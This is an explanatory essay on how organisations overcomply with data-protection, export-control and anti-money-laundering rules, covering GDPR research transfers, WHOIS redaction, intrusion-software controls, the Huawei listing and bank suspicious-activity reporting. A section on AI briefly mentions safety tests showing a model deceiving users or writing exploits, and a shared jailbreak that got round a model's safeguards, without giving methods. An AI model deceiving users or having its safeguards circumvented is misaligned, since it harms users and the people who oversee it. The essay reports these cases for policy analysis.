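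There was no lawful way to make many of these transfers. The Statens Serum Institut, a government institute in Copenhagen, had supplied the NIH with data and samples from a Danish birth cohort for research on type 2 diabetes. After the GDPR took effect, the institute asked the NIH to return them unless it joined Privacy Shield or signed the standard clauses. The NIH could not join Privacy Shield, which was open only to organisations regulated by the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation, and it could not sign the clauses because they conflicted with US federal law. The terms that caused problems for American public bodies included compensation for the other party's losses and the right of Europeans to sue.

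The other routes were no better. A specially drafted contract needed a regulator's approval, but regulators had no process for reviewing such contracts because the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the regulators, had not said what the contracts must contain. Participants in older studies had rarely consented to the specific risks of a transfer. So the Danish institute was mostly obeying the law when it refused to send more data. But it could have been more accommodating, since it still demanded the samples even though the NIH had proposed negotiations.

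In other cases the parties eventually reached an agreement. A study preparing for trials in two rare inherited movement disorders had 20 American sites, one in France and one in Germany. The investigators could not accept several terms the GDPR required, including audits by a foreign body and the jurisdiction of foreign courts. After almost two years of legal discussion, they agreed to do their best to inform existing participants again and to share data only with researchers of neurodegenerative disease. About five related studies had similar trouble. Some of the delay came from solving a real legal problem and some probably came from caution, but the academies' account doesn't give enough detail to tell how much was due to each.

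Two Alzheimer's projects, one based in the EU and one at the University of Pennsylvania, could not pool their genetic data, and this is the clearest case where the obstacle may have been caution rather than the law. Pennsylvania is a private university, and the academies say that standard clauses have worked well for such universities, so a lawful route may have existed. After July 2020, however, the European side would have had to assess American surveillance law before using it. Researchers at University College Dublin avoided the question by analysing their European and non-European data separately and combining only the results. This was lawful, but it can weaken the statistics and introduce errors.

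Most of the direct evidence for fear is testimony. Science|Business reported that many laboratories had "played it safe" and delayed projects because the rules were confusing and the costs of non-compliance high. Rosa Castro, a policy officer at one of the academy networks, said that small universities might lack the lawyers to interpret the rules. Both explanations are plausible, but neither source gave a count of lawful transfers that institutions refused.

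Dove argues that the GDPR impedes international research no more than the 1995 directive it replaced, and in many ways less. The directive already set strict conditions for sending data abroad. If Dove is right, the new wording can't explain why transfers stopped in 2018. Larger fines and greater publicity are better explanations. That would be deterrence, but much of it may have been benign, with institutions starting to obey a rule they had overlooked.

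Overcompliance is easier to see in the ethics committees that approve clinical studies. The GDPR gives these committees no particular role, but many rule on how researchers should comply with it. *Challenges related to data protection in clinical research* (2022) surveyed 191 investigators, committee members and legal experts across the EU and the UK. Ten of the 16 legal experts and 22 of the 29 investigators who answered the relevant question said committees sometimes insisted on consent as the legal basis.

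Most of the legal experts interviewed for the study opposed relying on consent in clinical trials, but often used it because a local committee wanted it. Like the American review boards that refused waivers under HIPAA, these committees may be refusing an option that the law allows. In some countries, however, national law requires consent. The samples are very small. None of the legal experts had stopped working with a hospital over the issue.

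### Domain records

The GDPR's effect on domain records is much easier to measure. When somebody registers a name such as example.com, the company that sells it (the registrar) records the owner's name, address, telephone number and email. For decades anyone could look these up in a public directory called WHOIS. Spammers used it, as did police, security researchers and trademark lawyers trying to find out who was behind a website.

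ICANN, the organisation that oversees generic domains such as .com and .org, required registrars to publish domain holders' contact details in the public WHOIS directory until the GDPR made it unlawful to publish many individuals' data. On 17 May 2018, eight days before the law took effect, ICANN adopted an emergency policy, the *Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data* (2018), which aimed to maintain WHOIS "to the greatest extent possible". But the policy let registrars apply the new restrictions worldwide where this was commercially reasonable, or where they could not technically limit them to data under the GDPR. It also did not require registrars to distinguish people from companies.

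In *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study*, Aaron, Chapin and colleagues (2021) checked a random sample of 3,000 domains in late 2020. They also looked up the old records for the 1,420 domains that already existed in April 2018.

| Owner's details in WHOIS | Early 2018 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 75.7% | 13.5% |
| Hidden behind a privacy or proxy service | 24.3% | 29.2% |
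| Redacted under ICANN's new policy | – | 57.3% |

The share of domains with hidden owners rose from 24.3% to 86.5%. Aaron and colleagues estimate that about 11.5% of domains belonged to individuals whom the GDPR protects, so registrars and registries (the operators of endings such as .org) had redacted five times as many records as necessary. That ratio is uncertain because they could not tell whether people or companies owned 59% of the domains, and because a company's record can contain an employee's name, which the GDPR does protect. The study's sponsors included Facebook, Microsoft and DomainTools, which sells domain data, though Aaron and colleagues say none of the sponsors influenced it.

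A more conservative estimate from the same figures assumes that every record under the GDPR needed redaction. Only 23.1% of domains had an owner, registrar, registry or registry contractor in Europe, any of which would bring the record under the GDPR. The remaining redactions covered at least 34.2% of all domains, so by this estimate about 60% of the redaction went beyond what the GDPR required.

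*From WHOIS to WHOWAS* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion from 1.2 billion domain records collected in 2018 and 2019. Lu and colleagues reasoned that real contact details vary from one owner to the next, whereas a registrar hiding them fills thousands of records with nearly identical text. They used software to group similar records and measured the share that fit no group. At GoDaddy, the largest registrar, that share fell from about 89% of European owners' records in April 2018 to 0.2% in August. Lu and colleagues could compare European and non-European records at 88 registrars and registries that hid European details, and 80 of them hid non-European details too.

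### Why registrars hid so much

A large registrar told Lu and colleagues that, with only a week to respond to ICANN's policy, it was hard to work out which records the GDPR covered, so the company took the "safest" course and hid them all. That is defensive overcompliance, but the company also had an ordinary cost-saving reason, since it expected more privacy laws, such as California's, and wanted to avoid doing the work twice.

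ICANN's policy let registrars take the safest course, withholding addresses, without penalty. A registrar risked a large fine if it published the home address of a private individual in Belgium, but after May 2018 it risked nothing by hiding the address of a company in Texas, because ICANN no longer required it to publish. Hospitals long faced the same imbalance under HIPAA.

The GDPR did not require registrars to hide as many domain owners' contact details as they did. GoDaddy and Network Solutions are both American, with mostly American customers, many of them small businesses. In the 2020 sample, GoDaddy showed contact details for 6 of 882 domains and Network Solutions for 48 of 100. Network Solutions appeared to hide only European owners' details, so sorting by country was feasible. But it hid the details of European companies as well as people, which was still more than the law required.

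Fear and the short deadline can explain what registrars did in May 2018, but they explain late 2020 less well, because registrars by then had more than two years to sort their records. Several large registrars were also giving customers a free proxy service by that time, usually by default. Hiding everything saves staff time and pleases customers, so it would probably continue even if the fines disappeared.

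ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026), in force since August 2025, still leaves it to registrars whether to consider if an owner is a company and where it is located. They may do so "but are not required to". A revision in May 2026 added a timeline for answering urgent requests from authenticated authorities, such as when someone's life is in danger. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive of 2022 goes further. It requires member states to make registrars publish registration data that aren't personal, and answer legitimate requests for the rest within 72 hours. Registrars therefore have a legal reason to disclose data, in addition to their reason to withhold it.

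Much of the harm fell on security research. Lu and colleagues found 51 papers from leading conferences that had used WHOIS data, and 35 of them relied on details that registrars now hide. ICANN intended people with a legitimate purpose to be able to request hidden details, but according to a survey that Lu and colleagues cite, registrars and registries turned down over 70% of requests, for reasons such as the lack of a court order.

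### Reporting breaches within 72 hours

The GDPR can also lead organisations to report too much. An organisation that loses or exposes personal data must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Three days is often too short to establish what happened, and "unlikely" is a matter of judgement. A cautious organisation will therefore report when in doubt, much as banks do with suspicious payments.

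British organisations seem to have done this from the start. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in a September 2018 speech, *CBI Cyber Security*, that its breach line had received around 500 calls a week since May. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach fell below the reporting threshold. The ICO had spent the previous year denying rumours that organisations would have to report every breach and that it would hand out enormous fines from the first day.

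These were telephone calls, so the figure doesn't show how many needless reports organisations filed, and the phone line probably prevented some. In the same speech, James Dipple-Johnstone, the deputy commissioner, complained that some organisations were "over-reporting". According to Pinsent Masons' *ICO warns over reporting data breaches*, he said some wanted to be transparent, some wanted to manage "their perceived risk", and some thought they had to report everything. Only the second reason is clearly defensive. The third is a misunderstanding that better guidance could correct, and the ICO expected the problem to fade as organisations got used to the threshold.

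The duty still applies in Britain after its departure from the EU. The ICO's *Reporting processes* warns organisations that they may break the law if they miss the 72-hour deadline. Other European laws, including the EU AI Act, have since added incident-reporting duties.

### What people gained

Much of the information that disappeared from WHOIS deserved protection. Before 2018, people who registered a domain for a blog or a small campaign had to make their home address and telephone number public or use a proxy service, for which registrars typically charged. The GDPR gave individuals that protection free and by default.

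Large fines may have been necessary to get registrars to hide European owners' details. In a wider sample of 137 registrars, Lu and colleagues found that 32 had not fully hidden these details, and most of the 32 were very small companies. A few registrars hid names but left street addresses visible. Smaller penalties might have reduced overcompliance at large companies but left more people's details exposed at small ones.

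Medical research depends on volunteers, who have reason to care where their data go. The academies cite a review that found wide public support for sharing health data as long as safeguards protect confidentiality, and a 22-country survey in which relatively few people were willing to donate their own data for research. The Court of Justice was also addressing a real problem, since Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance. A research institute that sends a cohort's genetic data abroad cannot get them back if they turn out to be poorly protected there.

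Regulators have answered some of the doubts. In April 2020 the European Data Protection Board confirmed that researchers could use the GDPR's exceptions for initial transfers of Covid-19 data, though not for repeated ones. The Commission issued new standard clauses in 2021, but the academies had complained that the draft left the disputes over compensation and the right to sue unresolved. Guidance can also increase caution. The academies say that the Board's advice after the Privacy Shield ruling set a stricter standard for pseudonymisation than the GDPR does, one that might be impossible to meet for genetic data.

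### The law since 2025

In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, can be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder has means it could reasonably use to identify the people concerned. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank for comments, then passed the coded comments to the consultants Deloitte. Because the agency could identify the people who commented, the court found that it should have told them who would receive their comments.

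A foreign laboratory that receives coded data without the key may therefore not hold personal data. This should help research, but a cautious European institute still has reason to hesitate, because the case concerned the duty to inform people and did not settle how the rules on transfers abroad apply when only the sender can identify anyone. It is also hard to ensure that nobody could be identified from genetic data by reasonable means.

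The European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, changes the incentives more directly. Hospitals and other holders will have to make health data available for approved research. A public body in each country will issue permits, and researchers will analyse the data in a secure computing environment and export only anonymous results. The same bodies will be able to penalise holders that withhold data to obstruct its use, so a hospital could face a penalty for withholding data as well as for leaking it. Most of these duties do not apply until 2029.

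The new system will do less for collaboration with the United States. Molnár-Gábor and colleagues, writing about the 2022 draft, expected Europe's part in international genomics to remain restricted unless the law changed more deeply. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which replaced Privacy Shield in 2023, is open only to the kinds of organisation that could join Privacy Shield, so the NIH is still excluded.

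In November 2025 the Commission proposed a broader set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It would state in the GDPR that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, and would define scientific research more clearly. Organisations would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The higher threshold should reduce trivial reports, and the extra day would give organisations more time to find out what happened. But the regulator would stop hearing about moderate breaches, and an organisation that wanted to keep a breach quiet could more easily justify doing so by arguing that the risk was not high.

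## Export controls and security research

Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods, so an American engineer can break the law by emailing a design to a colleague abroad. The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They apply mostly to "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military uses. An organisation can be punished for sharing too much but not for withholding information it could legally share, as was true under HIPAA for many years.

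### When sharing knowledge is an export

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS publishes a control list of sensitive items. Anything else under the EAR is classed as EAR99 and can go to most countries without a licence. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk. Suppliers usually need a licence to send these organisations anything the EAR covers, even EAR99 items.

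The EAR treats the information needed to develop, produce or use an item as "technology". Lawfare explains that under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so a conversation in a California office can require a licence. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under the rule.

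Published information is mostly exempt from export controls, and so is research that scientists intend to publish. Since 2016 the exemption has expressly covered manuscripts that authors send to foreign editors and reviewers for publication. It doesn't cover what a company keeps confidential, which usually includes its accident reports and the details of its unpatched security flaws.

Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil liability is strict, so BIS can fine an exporter who did not know a licence was necessary. The statutory maximum is $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also ban a company from exporting. It takes good faith and self-disclosure into account, so an honest mistake usually costs far less than the maximum, but a lawyer cannot promise a client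 that an innocent error will go unpunished.

### The entry on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. In December 2013 the group, which then had 41 members, added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists. Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* says the purpose was to make it harder for bad actors to acquire technology for cyberattacks or surveillance. European companies such as Hacking Team and Gamma had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

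The agreed definition of intrusion software covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract data, alter data, or change a program's normal execution path so that the program runs instructions from outside.

The states controlled products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the software itself. One such product is the console an operator uses to run spyware on someone's phone. The states also controlled the technology "required" to develop intrusion software, and this second control alarmed security researchers.

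A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often writes an exploit, a short program that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that the flaw is real. An exploit usually has to defeat the phone's protections and make it run instructions from outside, which fits the definition of intrusion software. A useful report to the manufacturer explains how the exploit works, and that explanation might count as technology for developing intrusion software. Sending it to a manufacturer abroad would be an export, and showing it to a foreign colleague in the same country would be a deemed export.

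The exemption for published information was little help, because researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. A researcher might have needed a licence to warn the manufacturer privately, but would not have needed one to post the exploit online, where criminals could read it.

### The US draft of 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence to send the newly controlled items anywhere except Canada. Its preamble stated that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Hardly any of the usual licence exceptions would apply. The bureau would by default refuse a licence for anything with "zero-day" capabilities (the ability to exploit flaws that have no fix yet), and it could demand source code from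 applicants.

BIS meant to be more lenient in practice. It promised favourable treatment for US companies' subsidiaries and commercial partners in friendly countries, and expected to issue broad licences. It also admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

BIS officials denied that the draft covered bug reports. According to Threatpost, Randy Wheeler of BIS said on a conference call that "vulnerability research is not controlled," but that developing and testing an exploit would be. Researchers found this distinction hard to apply because they often test a vulnerability by writing an exploit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) warned that the US draft could be read to cover vulnerability reporting, which the British version of the same controls did not cover.

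By contrast, Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) argued that the controls targeted spyware and did not restrict research into exploits, or even their sale. The group, which campaigns against surveillance, cited a clarification that BIS had issued in June. But Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that its attempts at clarification had not resolved the draft's breadth or ambiguity.

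The researchers had the stronger argument. Wheeler's assurance is hard to reconcile with the preamble, and an official's remark on a conference call offers little protection under strict liability. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015), a law firm's note, also considered the alarm justified. But the objections are testimony and prediction, mostly from people the draft rule would have burdened. BIS received more than 250 comments and never put the draft into force, so nobody could observe its effects.

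### HP's withdrawal from a hacking contest

In Japan, which had already adopted the Wassenaar wording, the controls led a company to withdraw from a security contest. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them, had long sponsored the Pwn2Own contests. Researchers win prizes there for breaking into phones and browsers, and the organisers pass the flaws to the manufacturers. Threatpost reported that in 2015 the Initiative pulled out of the mobile contest planned for Tokyo that November after consulting its lawyers and compliance staff.

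In a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, HP blamed "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses". Trend Micro's *HP Pulls Out of Hacking Contest, Citing Changes to Wassenaar Arrangement* attributes the difficulty to the handover of each finding from the researcher to HP and then to the manufacturer. This had to happen on the spot, so a licence that arrived weeks later would have been useless.

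*Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions* (Goodin, 2015) reports that the contest's organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million researching the changes. HP did not give that figure itself. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, Ruiu (2015) called the contest the first real research casualty of the new wording but did not blame HP, given Japanese bureaucracy. He kept the contest going and looked for others to fund the prizes.

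If HP was right that each handover needed a licence, it was obeying a bad rule, not overcomplying. Later events raise some doubt about that. Trend Micro, a security company headquartered in Tokyo, bought the Zero Day Initiative from HP. *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced a contest there for 1 and 2 November 2017, with more than $500,000 in prizes. The Wassenaar states did not relax the wording until that December, so a sponsor could hold the contest under the old text, although a Japanese owner may have found the licences easier to get, or needed fewer of them.

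### The exemptions of 2017 and the US rule of 2021

The United States renegotiated with the other Wassenaar members, and in December 2017 they exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The members also narrowed the entry on software. The 2013 version covered anything that operated or communicated with intrusion software, while the current one covers tools for its "command and control".

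BIS adopted the controls in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement, and they took effect in March 2022. The US rule includes both exemptions. It also creates a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send most of the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover heavily sanctioned countries, and it restricts sales to the governments of some others, such as China and Russia.

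Microsoft objected that it would have to check whether researchers worked for a foreign government before it could collaborate with them. BIS kept the restriction. The exemption for disclosure is also limited to people fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix. Researchers who want to discuss an unpublished exploit with a foreign colleague who has no such role must rely on the licence exception or apply for a licence.

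The United States delayed for years after Japan and the EU had adopted the 2013 wording, which allows a useful comparison. If the wording deterred people from reporting flaws, reports to manufacturers from researchers in Japan and the EU should have fallen after adoption, relative to reports from American researchers. HP's withdrawal was one company's decision and doesn't show whether that happened.

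### Huawei and the standards bodies

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on the Entity List, citing an indictment that accused the company of violating US sanctions on Iran. By June 2020 the list also included 114 of Huawei's foreign affiliates, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020). Huawei was a leading member of the organisations that write technical standards for mobile networks. At these organisations' meetings, engineers from rival companies explain their proposals to each other, so an American who answered a Huawei engineer's question might have been releasing technology to a listed company.

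Within two weeks, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a New York-based professional society that publishes journals and standards, barred Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers before publication. They could still submit their own papers and attend meetings. Chinese scientists protested, and in early June the IEEE lifted the restriction after hearing from the Commerce Department.

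The bar on Huawei reviewers is the clearest instance of overcompliance under export law. The regulations already exempted manuscripts that authors send to foreign reviewers for publication, and the bar ended within days of official reassurance, with no change to the law. It would not have ended so quickly if the motive had been to keep Huawei out for other reasons. The episode was too short to do much measurable harm to research.

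Standards meetings were a harder legal problem. In August 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that the Export Administration Regulations did not cover information that was already public or that participants released for publication. But much standards work happens in small groups and private emails, where it was less clear that the advice applied. Reuters reported in May 2020 that engineers at some US companies had stopped engaging with Huawei in standards work because their employers were unsure what they could share. Industry and government officials complained that Huawei was gaining influence while Americans stayed silent.

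BIS relaxed the rules twice.

| Period | Listed companies covered | What US firms could share in standards work without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 – June 2020 | None | Only information outside the EAR, such as published material |
| June 2020 – September 2022 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Technology in the EAR99 class, or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons |
| From September 2022 | Every company on the Entity List | The same technology, equivalent software and certain cryptographic items |

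*US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Technology to Huawei* (2020) describes the 2020 rule as a response to requests from across the private sector. The rule covered only Huawei, though other listed entities were also members of standards organisations. Baker McKenzie (2022) reports that the comments BIS received still showed "lingering uncertainty" about organisations with listed members. According to CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, respondents also found the rule's definitions of "standards" and "standards organizations" confusing, so in 2022 BIS replaced both with a single definition of "standards-related activity".

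The second attempt was better received. Gesmer Updegrove's *Dept. of Commerce Gives Industry What It Asked For Regarding Entity List* (2022), from a law firm that had commented on the rule, found that it provided virtually everything commenters had asked for, in mostly clear language. Some legal work remains. Fenwick's *US Commerce Department Authorizes Release of Certain Technology and Software* points out that the authorisation removes only the Entity List's licence requirement, so controls based on the destination country or the intended use still apply.

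The evidence that US firms withdrew from standards bodies is testimony. BIS justified the 2022 rule by citing concerns from US industry, which wanted the restrictions eased, about whether licences were necessary. It is also hard to attribute Huawei's influence in these bodies to a US withdrawal, because Huawei had been increasing its contributions for years before the listing. Attendance lists and records of technical proposals from before and after May 2019, and after each clarification, would be much stronger evidence. If uncertainty about the law was the cause, American participation in the affected groups should have fallen in 2019 and recovered once the rules were clear.

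### Reasons for broad wording

Governments have reasons to word these controls broadly. If a control list names products, a spyware company can redesign its product to fall outside the list. The same exploit can also serve an attacker or a defender, so officials often cannot judge a transfer without knowing who will receive it. Exporters must name the recipient when they apply for a licence. Under the 2015 draft, BIS would also have considered human rights when reviewing applications. Finally, a government cannot take back knowledge once a foreign intelligence service has it.

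Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report security flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. An American who privately reports a flaw to a Chinese manufacturer may therefore also be disclosing it to the Chinese state before anyone has fixed it.

How well broad wording works depends on the officials who issue the licences. Italy controlled spyware under the 2013 Wassenaar entry, but it gave Hacking Team a general licence to export its products and did not revoke the licence until 2016. The 2017 exemptions also show that the Wassenaar states could protect most bug reports and still control spyware consoles.

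### AI models and safety findings

AI safety researchers can generally publish their findings without an export licence. Most unpublished findings, such as a test showing that a model deceives its users, are unlikely to be on the export control list. Tests of dangerous abilities are more difficult cases, because a full account of how a model wrote a working exploit or helped with a biological weapon may contain controlled technology. Foreign developers and government testers need these details to check their own models, but a cautious lawyer might let them see only a summary.

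The general AI export rules of 2025 and 2026 targeted chips, model weights and computing power rather than security research. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced chips and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded that rule and notes that the bureau never enforced it. The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts chip exports and the supply of large amounts of remote computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

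An order to a single company came closer to restricting safety work. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

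Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in a letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain Anthropic's models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence, Mayer Brown (2026) reports. Members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process the law sets out for emerging technologies, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). A senior Commerce official later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

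Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. This went further than the order required, much as internet registrars hid American companies' records to comply with a European law. But Anthropic said it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, according to GovConWire. Because it could not separate lawful users from unlawful ones and faced strict liability for each mistake, shutting down may have been the only safe way to comply. Greenberg Traurig advised other companies to review foreign nationals' access to any frontier model, in case the government restricted more models.

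The order could have interfered with safety testing because foreign safety researchers at Anthropic and foreign government testers would have lost access to the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the UK's AI Security Institute among those that had tested Fable's safeguards before its release. The controls lasted 18 days. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the department first exempted named organisations and their foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction, then withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June.

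How the order came about may matter more for future disclosure. Anthropic understood that the government issued it because someone had shared a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding narrow and said that other public models could do the same things. A developer that expects to have its product withdrawn over a modest weakness has a reason to keep such findings from officials, or to stop looking for them. This is an inference from the incentives, and Anthropic itself then did the opposite by opening a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks.

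In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only and, for the first time, did not submit a model to the UK AI Security Institute before release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, mentions the summer's export ban but does not say it was the reason. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to international partners. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra model around the same time, so US law evidently did not stop every American developer from working with British testers. Commercial caution or an informal government request could explain Anthropic's decision just as well as fear of export penalties.

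Both episodes show that export law can cut off access to a model that foreign researchers need to make their own findings, but neither is evidence that it kept a particular safety finding from crossing a border. How far the law can restrict access is unsettled because, as the Harvard Law Review explains, it is unclear whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner prompts its model and receives a reply. China proposed a clearer answer in October 2026. Its draft controls on 23 AI technologies cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exclude access through application programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under that draft, a foreign evaluator could test a Chinese model remotely without the developer needing an export licence.

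## Banks that report too much

Banks mostly risk punishment for staying silent about their customers, whereas hospitals, domain registrars and exporters mostly risked it for sharing information. American banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that collects the reports and lets investigators search them.

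### What a bank must report

The duty to file suspicious activity reports covers banks, casinos, insurers, stockbrokers, mutual funds and money-transfer companies, among others. Guidance from FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators explains that a bank must file if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the customer designed it to evade reporting rules. The bank generally has 30 days to file after detecting facts that may warrant a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

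The phrase "reason to suspect" causes trouble because it covers suspicions that a bank never had but that a regulator later thinks it should have had. The rule is deliberately vague because criminals can plan around a clear rule more easily. For example, banks must also report every cash transaction over $10,000, and criminals avoid these reports by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones, which is called structuring.

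FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, most of it on TD Bank, and wilful failure to report can be a crime. Reporting an innocent customer carries almost no risk for a bank, because no regulator fines banks for filing too much and federal law protects banks and their employees from lawsuits over the reports they file. The law also forbids them to tell the customer that a report exists.

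### Takáts's model of crying wolf

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006, published in a law and economics journal in 2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed how this imbalance can make reports useless. In the model, a bank pays to monitor a transfer and then gets a signal, usually correct, of whether it is suspicious or ordinary. The bank decides whether to file a report, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The government sees only whether the bank filed, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

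Consider a transfer that looks ordinary. Let q be the small chance that it is laundering anyway, I the chance that investigators would uncover laundering in an unreported transfer, F the fine and c the cost of filing. The bank files if the expected fine exceeds the cost of the report:

qIF > c, or F > c/(qI).

If the fine is too high, the bank reports transfers it does not find suspicious. The fine can also be so low that the bank would rather risk paying it than spend money on monitoring.

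As an invented example, suppose 100 of every 10,000 transfers are laundering and the bank's sign is right 90% of the time. The bank will find 1,080 transfers suspicious, of which 90 are laundering. Of the 8,920 that look ordinary, 10 are laundering, so q, the chance that an ordinary-looking transfer is laundering, is 1 in 892. Monitoring costs $5 a transfer, filing costs $100 a report, and investigators uncover 1% of the laundering that banks don't report. The bank will start reporting ordinary-looking transfers once the fine exceeds $100 × 892 × 100, or about $8.9 million.

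| Fine for a missed report | What the bank reports | Laundering among reported transfers | Laundering uncovered, out of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low to pay for monitoring | Nothing | – | 9 |
| $176,000 to $8.9 million | 1,080 suspicious transfers | 1 in 12 | 67 |
| Above $8.9 million | All 10,000 transfers | 1 in 100 | 9 |

In the middle row, investigators concentrate on the reported transfers. In the other two rows, they don't know where to look, so they spread the same average effort evenly over every transfer and uncover far less. Reporting everything therefore gives them no more information than reporting nothing, and it costs more.

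Takáts concludes that fines should be lower when laundering does more harm, because the government then investigates harder and banks fear any given fine more. By this reasoning, Congress made a mistake when it raised penalties in the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001.

Takáts proposes lower fines, or a period free of fines for banks with a good record of reporting. A fee for each report would also reduce excess reporting, because it raises the bank's cost of filing. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that each bank would still have a reason to file fewer reports but the industry would not pay more overall.

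The fee matters most when reports are cheap to produce. If software cut the filing cost in the example to 50 cents, no fine would work, since any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. With a $10 fee, fines from about $68,000 to $937,000 would work again.

### The evidence for crying wolf

Takáts compared trends in fines, reports and prosecutions. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 each year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 each year between 2001 and 2004. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN worried that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny", whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

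These trends fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN issued its first fines for missed reports, although other penalties had been rising since 1996. Prosecutors may also have shifted their attention to terrorism cases after 2001. Takáts argues that the amount of laundering was roughly constant, but laundering is hidden, so estimates of it are imprecise.

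Filings rose about sevenfold, from under 700,000 in 2004 to 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. Some of the growth came from rules that required more kinds of businesses to file, and some may reflect more fraud.

Better data from Italy count against a simple version of the theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared inspected banks, before and after their inspections, with banks that had not been inspected. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, but the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Some banks had evidently been reporting too little. In Takáts's terms, the pressure on them was below the range in which fines work well, so increasing it helped.

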